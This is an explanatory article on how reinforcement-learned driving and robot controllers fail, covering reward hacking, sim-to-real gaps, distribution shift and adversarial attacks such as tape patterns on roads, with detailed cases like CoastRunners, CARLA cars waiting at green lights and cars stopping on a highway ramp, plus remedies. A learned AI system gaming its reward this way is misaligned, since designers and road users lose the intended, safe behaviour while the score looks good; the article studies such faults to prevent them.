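# How reinforcement-learned driving and robot controllers fail and are defeated

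## How a controller is learned and where it can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and shifts towards the actions that led to high scores. Engineers use it to build controllers, the software that decides many times a second how far to turn a steering wheel or where a robot should put its foot. In the older approach, a programmer writes the strategy in code. With reinforcement learning, engineers need only simulate the situations of interest and define a score to maximise, as Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning* explains for the company's four-legged robot Spot. Training then finds the strategy, which is stored in the numerical weights of a neural network and is hard for people to read.

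*Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) reports that training entirely in simulation has become a widely used way to make legged robots walk. The review covers robots that inspect oil and gas platforms and carry parcels to front doors. The Chinese supplier Momenta (2026) announced in April that a driving model trained partly by reinforcement learning had entered mass production. Tesla's June release notes for its supervised self-driving software, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11* (2026), list an upgrade to the reinforcement-learning stage of training. Waymo also trains its driving software with rewards and penalties in a simulator, and its robotaxis were operating in ten cities in February, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026).

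### States, actions and rewards

Suppose a car's only job is to follow its lane along one kilometre of road. The *state* is the full condition of the car and its surroundings at one moment, including things no sensor picks up, such as how much grip the tyres have left. The *observation* is the part that reaches the controller. In this example, it consists of the car's heading, its speed and its distance from the lane centre as measured by a camera. A dry road and a road with thin ice can produce the same observation, and a controller without memory will then steer the same way on both.

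Ten times a second the car takes an *action*, a steering angle and a throttle setting. The *policy*, or controller, is the learned function that turns the observation into the next action. The *reward function* is the formula that scores each step of behaviour during training, and the *return* is the sum of those rewards over one drive. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return, usually with later rewards counting for less:

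$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything that varies between drives: the starting position, the sensor noise, and the randomness in the policy's choices.

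A rare crash can have little effect on this average. If a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 points and happens once in 100,000 drives, it lowers the expected return by a hundredth of a point, which a slightly smoother ride could offset.

### Learning by trial and error

Most walking policies are trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO is a policy-gradient method, so it adjusts the policy's weights directly to raise the return. It runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps, usually in many simulated copies at once. A value function predicts the return from each state. An action's *advantage* is positive if things went better than predicted after it and negative if they went worse. PPO then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less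 likely, discards the old data, and runs the new policy.

The danger is a step that is too large, because the data describe only what happened under the old policy. PPO therefore limits what an update can gain. It maximises

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage and $\rho_t$ is the probability of the action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that went well and had a probability of 10% brings no further gain once its probability passes 12%. Schulman's team tried this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, since on one task the training left the policy far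 worse than random.

The algorithm in this loop receives observations, actions and reward numbers, and nothing in the loop refers to lanes, balance or safety. If an action scores well because of a mistake in the reward or the simulator, the algorithm makes that action more likely, just as it does with good driving.

### Why training runs in simulation and the weights then stay fixed

Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) estimate in *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* that learning a stable two-legged gait by trial and error takes tens of millions of interactions, which would mean months of continuous running on a physical robot. The robot would wear out, fall often, and need someone to pick it up. In a simulator, falls are harmless and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once. Péter Fankhauser, the head of ANYbotics, which makes the four-legged inspection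 robot ANYmal, says in Inside Unmanned Systems' *From Robot to Colleague* that an hour of such training is enough to teach a robot to walk.

Another reason to train driving controllers in simulation is that recordings of real traffic show only what happened after the human driver's choices, not what would have followed different ones. In a simulator that responds to every braking and steering decision, a small error puts the car in a slightly worse position, from which the next error grows. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* says that fixed datasets miss these compounding errors.

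Before the policy goes into use, engineers usually freeze its weights. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) describe validating a model and then freezing it as standard practice in safety-critical systems, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Similarly, a draft UN resolution on AI in road vehicles, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that software updates should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. Bao and colleagues point out that a robot policy that keeps adapting is hard to verify, because the running policy is no longer the one engineers tested.

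A policy with frozen weights can still adjust if it has memory, for example by inferring from the last few steps that the ground is slippery and walking accordingly. Companies also retrain policies offline. When Boston Dynamics can recreate a fall in simulation, it adds the fall to the training or evaluation set. Before customers get the new policy, the company runs it on a test fleet that walks for more than 2,000 hours a week. In its Spot robot, the learned policy also works together with an older controller built on a model of the robot's physics. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that checks the trajectories the learned model produces. In such systems, a bad output from the policy does not necessarily make the machine move badly.

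But freezing the controller also leaves every copy of the machine with the same weaknesses until the next update, and anyone who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it.

### Four sources of failure

Suppose the lane-keeping car fails. Four different faults could be responsible, and the repair for one does little for the others.

**The reward differs from the aim.** The designers want the car to reach the end of the road, in its lane, without hitting anything. This *true reward* is hard to measure at every step, so they train on a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in that gives one point for each tenth of a second the car spends within 30 centimetres of the lane centre. A perfect drive at 20 metres per second lasts 50 seconds and earns 500 points. A car that stands still on the centre line until the simulator's two-minute limit earns 1,200. Discounting shrinks the parked car's lead but does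 not remove it, so training produces a car that stays parked. This is *reward hacking*, in which behaviour the designers did not want earns a high proxy reward. Anyone who looks only at the score will miss the fault, though it is easy to see by watching the car in the simulator.

The obvious fix is *reward shaping*, which means giving extra reward, on top of the reward for the outcome, to guide learning. For example, the designers might add a point for every metre of progress. But if their formula counts metres driven instead of metres gained along the road, a car that shuttles back and forth on the centre line scores higher than both the parked car and the good driver. Frey and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often needs extensive shaping before a robot walks at all, so designers have many chances to make this kind of mistake.

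**The simulator differs from the world.** With a sound reward, the car learns to drive well in a simulator where the front wheels turn the instant the command arrives. On the physical car, the steering takes a fifth of a second to respond, and the car travels four metres in that time. Each correction comes late and overshoots, so the car weaves out of its lane. Such differences make up the *sim-to-real gap*. For walking robots, Bao and colleagues trace the gap to errors in the robot's modelled masses and motors, the contact between foot and ground, the sensors, and the simulator's numerical shortcuts. Simulators often treat motors as perfect sources of force, and policies trained with such motors tend to be too aggressive or badly timed. Many policies also train only on hard, flat ground and then fail on carpet or grass.

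The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which randomly varies the simulator's physics, noise and disturbances during training so that one policy learns to handle many conditions. For the car, each simulated drive would start with new random values for steering delay (between zero and 0.3 seconds), tyre grip and camera noise. If the real car falls within those ranges, the policy should work on it without further training. Choosing the ranges is largely guesswork. Ranges that are too narrow leave out the real car, while overly wide ones may make the task impossible or the policy too cautious. Even good ranges produce an average solution that isn't the best one for any particular machine.

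**The situation in use differs from those in training.** A controller can fail even when the simulator matches the car exactly. Suppose every training road had white lines, and the car comes to roadworks where temporary yellow lines lead left and the old white ones run straight on into the barrier. The car follows the white ones. This is *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. The simulator could have shown yellow lines, but nobody included them, and domain randomization would have helped only if someone had thought of varying the lines. According to Bao and colleagues, learned policies are typically robust only within the range of conditions that training covered. Distribution shift overlaps with the sim-to-real gap, since a wet road that the simulator lacks could count as either. A practical way to distinguish them is to ask whether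 the designers should have measured the car more accurately or trained the controller on more kinds of road.

**Someone chooses the situation to cause failure.** A person who wants the car to leave the road could lay strips of white tape on it, watch how the car steers, and adjust the strips over some hundreds of attempts until a pattern sends the car into the ditch. Ordinary testing would not have found this pattern, because dirt and wear would practically never produce it by chance. A million uneventful kilometres show that bad patterns are rare, but that doesn't protect the car from someone who is searching for one.

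The fixed policy under attack is the *victim*. The *adversary* is whatever someone optimises to make the victim fail. The tape is a *perturbation*, in this case a bounded change to what the policy senses. Other perturbations alter the policy's commands or push on the machine. The adversary can also be another agent. An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to beat one particular victim by acting in the shared environment. For example, an attacker could train the driver of a second car to make this one crash only by how it moves in traffic.

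Designers can prepare a policy for other agents through *self-play*, in which it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. The victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked were simulated robots in contests such as sumo and penalty kicks. They had trained against old versions of their opponents for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps, which gave them a lot of experience with a narrow range of opponents. *Adversarial training* goes further by exposing the policy to attacks during training so that it learns to withstand them.

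### What an attacker can see and change

Whether an attack is a practical danger depends on what the attacker needs to carry it out. A *threat model* specifies what the attacker can see and change. Someone who puts tape on the road can change the road surface and watch the car. Someone who can write false numbers directly into the camera's output is far more powerful, but also far less common. Gleave and colleagues stress this difference for driving, where pedestrians and other drivers can affect what the camera picks up only through physical actions and cannot alter pixels at will.

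Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a *white-box* attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to give it inputs and observe its outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between, as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. In work on learned controllers, the distinction usually depends on whether the attacker has access to the weights. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversary unlimited access to the victim's actions but no access to its weights or internal activations, and classified this as a black-box attack.

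With a copy of the lane-keeping car's weights, a white-box attacker can calculate which small change to the camera image will turn the wheel furthest. A black-box attacker has to find such a change by experiment, but he can buy the same model of car and test it on a private road. Because the weights are frozen, what works on his car should work on every other car with that software.

NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test against the worst case. The significance of a published attack therefore depends on how much access the attacker had. A black-box attack that uses only physical means should worry the owner of a deployed car. A white-box attack on raw pixels reveals a weakness in the policy but doesn't show whether anyone could exploit it on the road. For defences, white-box tests are the stronger evidence, because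 a defence that has held only against black-box attackers may fail as soon as the weights leak.

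## How driving policies exploit their rewards

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which players score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a policy that learned to play it. The game gives no points for getting around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that a policy with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the policy found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players.

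DeepMind (2020) explains the case as reward shaping that changed which behaviour scores best. Shaping cannot do this if it is *potential-based*, meaning that the extra reward at each step equals the change in some quantity that depends only on the current state, such as the boat's position along the course. A boat that circles then loses on one half of the loop what it gained on the other. Changing the game would also have worked, for instance by permanently removing each target once a boat hits it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction between flawed rewards, which designers have to rewrite, and loopholes in the training environment, which they have to close, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy.

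### Waiting at green lights

Simulated cars have found similar shortcuts. Roach, a driving policy from 2021, became a common starting point for reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its reward adds up terms that measure how close the car is to a desired speed, position and heading, which handwritten rules compute at every step. The rules set the desired speed to zero at a red light, so a car stopped there collects the full speed reward.

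In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) retrained Roach on a newer, harder set of CARLA routes and found that it sometimes learned to wait at green lights. Traffic lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that stays put through the green soon gets another long red light, where it can easily earn more reward by waiting.

Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 5, and the speed term gives one point per second for matching the desired speed and nothing for standing still when the car should move. A car that waits forever earns 30 of every 35 possible points, or 86%, with almost no risk of a collision. A car that has not yet learned to drive, and crashes within five seconds of setting off, earns at most five points before the drive ends. Skilled driving would score higher than waiting even under this faulty reward, earning all 35 points.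 But waiting is a *local optimum* because every small change to the policy, such as creeping forward or sometimes driving off, lowers the score until the policy has learned to drive well.

This fits what happened later in training. The policy that Jaeger and colleagues show stopped at a green light had trained for only about 2 million steps, and many of their runs eventually got past this stage. But the finished policies still slowed down before green lights. In one drive, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second as it approached the light and sped up to 5 after passing it. Jaeger's team presumes that slowing down improves the chance of catching the next red.

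The rules behind the Roach reward also limit how well a policy can drive. A route planner chooses the car's lane in advance, including exactly where to change lanes, without taking traffic into account. Training ends the drive if the car strays more than 3.5 metres from that lane. If another vehicle occupies the target lane at the chosen spot, the car has to stop and wait, possibly in the middle of a highway. Jaeger and colleagues often saw the car change lanes anyway and crash.

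A reward without such guidance can also fail. Jaeger's team discusses an earlier reward by Lu and colleagues that only penalized collisions and leaving the road. When other traffic reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward is never to move. Lu's policy learned to drive only because its training also included imitation of human drivers, and because the surrounding cars replayed recorded movements and would hit a stationary car.

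### A reward for completing the route

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum of terms with a single source of reward, progress along the route:

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{t,i} - T$$

$RC_t$ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in step $t$. Each factor $p_{t,i}$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks the reward while the car breaks a soft rule. For example, the speeding factor falls linearly from 1 at the speed limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it, so a car going 4 km/h too fast keeps half of its reward. Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane sets a factor to 0. The drive ends if the car commits a serious fault, which means colliding, running a red light or stop sign, leaving the road, straying 30 metres from the route, or standing still for more than 90 seconds. $T$ is an additional penalty of 1 point for collisions and running red lights, and 0 otherwise.

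The penalty is small on purpose. The training routes are about one kilometre long, so ten metres of driving earn roughly one point. A policy early in training that crashes after 30 metres can still score higher than one that never sets off. With a penalty of 50 points, staying parked would score higher until the policy had learned to drive half the route. A crash reduces the total reward mainly because the car can no longer earn points on the rest of the route.

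The design follows three principles. First, the total reward is finite because a car can complete at most 100% of its route. Second, the reward specifies what the car should achieve but not how, so it no longer includes handwritten desired speeds and lanes. Third, the behaviour that earns the most reward also scores best in the final evaluation, and a car waiting at a green light earns nothing because it completes none of its route.

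To compare the two rewards, Jaeger's team varied the mini-batch, the number of recorded steps from which PPO computes each update. Larger mini-batches let engineers run many simulators in parallel and train on far more data. The results are driving scores, averaged over five training runs and given with the standard deviation between runs. A driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

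| Reward used in training | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

In the collapse to 2, the policy did not drive at all on many routes, and green lights were not the cause. A car standing still in its lane has the right position and heading, so it loses only the speed reward. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that larger mini-batches reduce the random variation in the updates that would otherwise help a policy escape a local optimum.

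At their better settings, the two rewards are only four points apart, less than the spread between Roach's training runs. The larger gain came from the scale of training that the new reward made possible. With 300 million training steps, a mini-batch of 16,384 and other changes such as a wider view of the surroundings, the policy reached a driving score of 64, compared with 22 for Roach with its original settings. A rule-based planner called PDM-Lite still did better, with 73, but it receives the type and parameters of each staged hazard in advance and has special rules for some of them. All these planners received exact positions of the road and traffic instead of camera images, and Jaeger's team did not test the policy on a real car.

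The simple reward also had a loophole when the team moved to nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. Every nuPlan simulation lasts exactly 15 seconds, even if the car reaches the end of its route earlier. A car that finished early could earn no more reward and so lost nothing by crashing, and the policies drove aggressively. The team fixed this by turning 60% of the available reward into a constant bonus for every step the car survives.

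Another nuPlan result suggests that summing reward terms is not always harmful. The nuPlan evaluation adds up weighted scores for progress, safety distance, speed-limit compliance and comfort. When Jaeger and colleagues built the same weights into the reward and doubled the training data, the score in non-reactive traffic rose from 91.3 to 93.9. The same kind of reward made policies worse in CARLA, where they again got stuck in the local optimum of not driving. In nuPlan, a car starts the simulation at the speed of the recorded human driver, so it cannot avoid driving. Whether a policy gets stuck in a bad local optimum therefore depends on how its drives begin as well as on the reward formula.

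### Stopping on the highway ramp

In the green-light case, better training tends to help because good driving earns more than waiting. When the unwanted behaviour earns the most reward, better training tends to make the problem worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) simulated a highway with an on-ramp, where a learned policy controlled the acceleration of a few cars and the many others followed a standard model of human driving. The true reward was a short average travel time, and the proxy was a seemingly equivalent measure, high average speed.

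Suppose 19 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, the others have to make room, and all 20 travel at, say, 25 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the others continue at 30, and the average over all 20 cars is 28.5. The proxy reward is therefore higher when the car stops, although its passengers never arrive. In the experiment, policies with small neural networks merged and slowed the traffic slightly, while policies with larger networks learned to stop on the ramp, which scored higher.

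Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies of this kind in four simulated settings: traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some gave a relevant goal too little weight, some measured the wrong quantity, as in the merge case, and some measured the right quantity in too small an area. They then varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly, and a different kind of behaviour appeared above a certain size.

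Three of the four sudden shifts occurred in traffic tasks. Besides the merge case, policies went wrong when the proxy penalised lane changes too lightly and when it measured speed only near the merge. Penalising acceleration too lightly did not cause this harm. Because Pan's team designed the proxies to be faulty, the figure of five out of nine is little guide to how often rewards fail in practice. The results do show that some errors in a reward are harmless, and that designers may not be able to tell which ones from a small model. Finer control had an effect similar to that of a larger network. When the team let the policy choose its acceleration in smaller steps, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

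A sudden shift is hard to foresee from a trend, so Pan and colleagues also tried to detect it afterwards. Their detectors compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy that people have checked, and flag the new one if the two differ a lot. They tested three detectors on 23 policies for the merge case, seven of which were bad. The detectors rated a random bad policy as more suspect than a random good one 53%, 55% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of the benchmark's five tasks.

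### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that sensible designers choose average speed as a reward because they have ordinary driving in mind. When people drive normally, higher average speeds go with shorter journeys. This correlation fails only when a policy does something human drivers hardly ever do, such as stopping on a ramp indefinitely.

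Their definition of reward hacking builds on this idea. It starts from a *reference policy*, which in the traffic case is a standard model of human driving. A reward function is a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy achieves less true reward than the reference policy. The definition excludes rewards that were never related to the aim, as well as policies that are imperfect but do at least as well as the reference policy.

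Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between average speed and travel-time reward in the merge case, the only negative one in their tests. This is compatible with Laidlaw's result because Pan's team measured the correlation on drives by its own learned policies, while Laidlaw's team measured it on human-like driving. So a designer who checks a proxy only against recordings of normal traffic can conclude that it works and still get a policy that blocks the ramp.

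The remedy is to reward the policy for the proxy but penalise it for entering situations that are rare under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on what this achieves. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the new policy's gains over the reference policy in average discounted true reward and proxy reward, each counted in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Then

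$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Nobody can observe the left side during training. On the right, the second term in the numerator grows with $\chi^2$ (chi-squared), which measures how much the new policy and the reference policy differ in how often each situation and action occurs. It becomes very large if situations and actions that are common under the new policy almost never occur under the reference policy.

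Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and a new policy improves the proxy by two standard deviations. If it stays fairly close to human driving, with a $\chi^2$ of 4, the second term is 1.2 and the true reward must rise by at least one standard deviation. Now suppose the policy spends half its time standing on the ramp, where the human model spends a thousandth of its time. That alone makes $\chi^2$ about 249 and the second term about 9.5, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

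Many methods for keeping a policy near a reference compare only the actions they would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this can miss the problem, because small differences in action add up over a long drive. A car that brakes slightly harder than a human at every step soon comes to a halt. Their method therefore compares the situations the policies reach, using a second neural network that learns to distinguish the new policy's situations and actions from those of the reference. Training subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the network can easily tell them apart.

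In the traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of total travel time, given here in thousands, so values closer to zero are better. The human-like reference policy scored −2.28. Training on average speed without a penalty scored −57.38, about 25 times worse. The best version of the penalty scored −1.15, which is about half the reference policy's travel time and not far from the −0.93 of a policy trained directly on the true reward. A penalty comparing only actions also worked fairly well here, scoring −1.29, but it failed to beat the reference policy in two of the other settings.

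These figures come from the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer without access to the true reward would not know which one that is. The theory gives a formula for the strength, but the designer would have to estimate one of its terms, the correlation $r$. The method also needs a reference policy worth staying close to, and it discourages good solutions that no human driver would try.

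Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, change the reward instead. Their method first trains a policy on the faulty proxy. An evaluator then compares pairs of drives, one from that policy and one from a reference policy, and chooses the better of each pair. The method uses these choices to learn a correction that is added to the proxy. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method favours corrections that lower the worse drive's score and leave the better drive's score unchanged. It then trains a new policy on the corrected reward and repeats the process. The reference policy can be mediocre because it only provides a contrast. On the benchmarks of Pan and colleagues, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, but a computer model generated the evaluator's answers, so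 the tests do not show how well it works with human judgements.

### What happens when a reward term is missing

Several driving systems published in 2026 still use a reward with many terms, and their developers have measured how much each term contributes. Most are *end-to-end*, meaning one network turns camera images directly into a planned movement. In *PerlAD*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained such a network to imitate an expert driver's paths and used reinforcement learning only to train its control of speed. Their reward contains large penalties for collisions (50 points for a pedestrian, 30 for a vehicle) and for crossing solid lines, a bonus of at most one point for progress, and a penalty for distance from the expert's recorded movement. They removed terms and tested the resulting networks on ten difficult CARLA routes.

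| Terms in the reward | Driving score | Collisions per 100 metres |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 74.00 | 0.09 |
| Without progress | 67.26 | 0.21 |
| Without distance from the expert | 65.66 | 0.31 |
| Without progress and lane-keeping | 63.54 | 0.41 |
| Distance from the expert only | 53.58 | 0.83 |

With only ten routes, a difference of a few points may be due to chance, but the drop to 53.58 is large. Imitation alone did not teach the policy to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues wanted to abolish guidance like the distance term, because it specifies how to drive. Gao's team needed the term because their rules did not cover everything a good driver does, such as slowing down at stop signs. Jaeger's reward covers stop signs explicitly by ending the drive. Gao and colleagues want to drop the distance term eventually and learn a fuller reward from human preferences.

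In another system, a reward with too few terms made the policy worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-VLA*, trained a model on recorded driving, then rewarded it with NAVSIM's driving benchmark score plus a check that its output had the right format. Its progress score rose from 86.3 to 93.5, but its scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping a safe time gap each fell by 1.1 to 1.5 points, and the total fell from 88.5 to 87.2. Adding a term for the geometry of the planned path's end point raised the total to 89.7, and adding another for the quality of the model's written reasoning raised it to 90.3.

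NAVSIM already multiplies its score by factors for collisions and for leaving the road, much as Jaeger's reward does, but the policy still traded safety for speed. One reason may be that Chen and colleagues trained on the first version of the benchmark's score and evaluated on the second. Progress makes up 5/12 of the score's weighted part in the first version and 5/16 in the second. A policy optimised for the first version would therefore pursue progress further than the second rewards.

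How a reward term scales an error can matter more than whether the term is included. In *DriveMLP* (2026), removing the speed reward lowered the nuPlan score from 90.38 to 87.44. Keeping all the terms but using the raw distance error, rather than converting it to a bounded scale, lowered the score to 50.49. A term can also help without directly rewarding safety or progress. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that a bonus for varied behaviour during training raised its driving score from 83.4 to 85.2.

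Some developers now look for loopholes before they train. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) evaluates its policy with a benchmark score that compares a planned path with up to three rater-graded paths. The score checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a policy could swerve in between without losing points. It also counts only the best match, so a policy could specialise in whichever graded path is easiest to copy. The training reward instead checks the position every second and averages over the graded paths with fixed weights that the policy cannot influence. The paper still reports results with the original score, which keeps them comparable with those of other systems.

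## Checking a driving reward before training

A reward function is a formula, so anyone can calculate by hand the reward it gives for a particular drive and find some faults before any training. Designers usually discover a faulty reward by training a policy and watching what it does. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight checks based on calculating rewards this way and applied them to 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 in which researchers trained driving policies by reinforcement learning. For ten of these, they set out the full reward function, usually with help from its designers.

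| Check | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
| Preference order | One drive scores above another that people agree is better |
| Risk tolerance | Driving scores above parking even at a crash rate that people would not accept |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies keep doing something undesirable that raises their return |
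| Missing attributes | The reward leaves out an outcome that matters |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked good |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end a drive |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault. Failing one of the last four is only a warning.

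### Rewards for a way of driving

Standard textbooks advise designers to reward outcomes and let the system learn how to achieve them. Of the 19 publications, 13 clearly departed from this advice, and two more arguably did. Their reward functions included bonuses for overtaking or keeping a large distance from other vehicles, and penalties for leaving the lane centre, changing lanes or not steering straight. Such terms can discourage good driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, also penalises a car for moving away from a swerving driver. One team working with a racing game noticed that its cars did not find the best line around the track, partly because the reward encouraged them to stay near the middle.

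Terms for real outcomes can also conflict with safety. A term for fuel cost discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this differs from rewarding lane position because designers actually want to save fuel. If the weights are right, the fuel a policy saves is worth what it gives up on other goals. But a policy that gives up safety to stay nearer the lane centre gains nothing that anyone wanted for its own sake.

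Eight of the ten rewards that Knox's team examined closely included shaping, which means terms added only to help learning. None of the eight papers identified which terms were shaping and which were the true reward, or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the policy can reach, so the harm is hard to notice without this information. Most of the eight papers also evaluated their policies by measures other than the return. Readers therefore can't easily tell whether a policy crashed because training was incomplete or because the reward encouraged crashing.

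### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They gave the agent extra reward for getting closer to the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

Suppose one lap takes the bicycle from 100 metres from the goal to 80 metres and back. If it gets a point for each metre it moves closer and loses nothing for moving away, it gets 20 points per lap and can repeat the lap forever.

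Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number that rates how promising each state $s$ is. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is then

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let the potential be minus the distance to the goal in metres, and ignore discounting for a moment by setting $\gamma = 1$. The first half of the lap pays 20 points, the second half costs 20, and the lap as a whole pays nothing.

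With discounting, let $F_k$ be the extra reward at step $k$ of a ride that lasts $T$ steps. The total is then

$$F_1 + \gamma F_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} F_T = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(\text{end}) - \Phi(\text{start})$$

Every state along the way enters this sum twice, with a plus sign when the bicycle arrives and a minus sign when it leaves. Both entries carry the same discount, so they cancel. This leaves the potential of the starting state, which doesn't depend on the policy, and a final term that is zero if the ride ends at the goal and shrinks towards zero if the ride goes on forever. A bicycle that starts 100 metres away therefore collects 100 points of shaping whether it rides to the goal or circles forever. Only the true reward differs between the two rides, so the best policy is the same with or without the shaping.

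Ng's team also proved that no other kind of extra reward offers this guarantee in every environment. In 2003, Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the learner's first guess of how valuable each state is. A bad guess slows learning, but experience can correct it.

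The guarantee holds only if every state that ends an episode has a potential of zero, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. This includes crashes, and it can make them attractive early in training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained policies with PPO to cross small grids, some of which contained a line of lava with a single gap. Their potential was zero at the goal and in the lava, and negative everywhere else. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava therefore earned about 0.5 points of shaping, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The lava brings no advantage over a whole episode, but a policy that has just begun to learn does not yet account for this. With a potential based on straight-line distance, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 training steps ended in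 the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. In a simulator, such failures only waste time, but they could damage a physical robot.

The choice of potential also mattered. A potential based on straight-line distance often rewards moving toward the lava instead of the gap. Policies trained with it reached the goal in 61% of final tests, compared with 76% without shaping, a difference that may be due to chance. With a potential based on the shortest safe path, policies reached the goal in 93% of tests. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried a bonus like the bicycle's, which rewarded progress without penalizing moving away. None of the 20 policies trained with it learned the task, and almost all of them went in loops in the final tests.

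### A crash that scores higher than parking

To check a reward's preference order, the designer picks two drives that practically everyone would rank the same way and calculates the return of each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could do this for nine of the ten reward functions, since collisions were apparently impossible in the tenth function's task. In seven of the nine, the drive that ended in a crash had the higher return.

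| Driving task | Crash halfway | Parked | Successful drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA benchmark | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout in CARLA | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| CARLA, combined with imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| CARLA, with a separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| CARLA, with a prescribed speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Highway with overtaking | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
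| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

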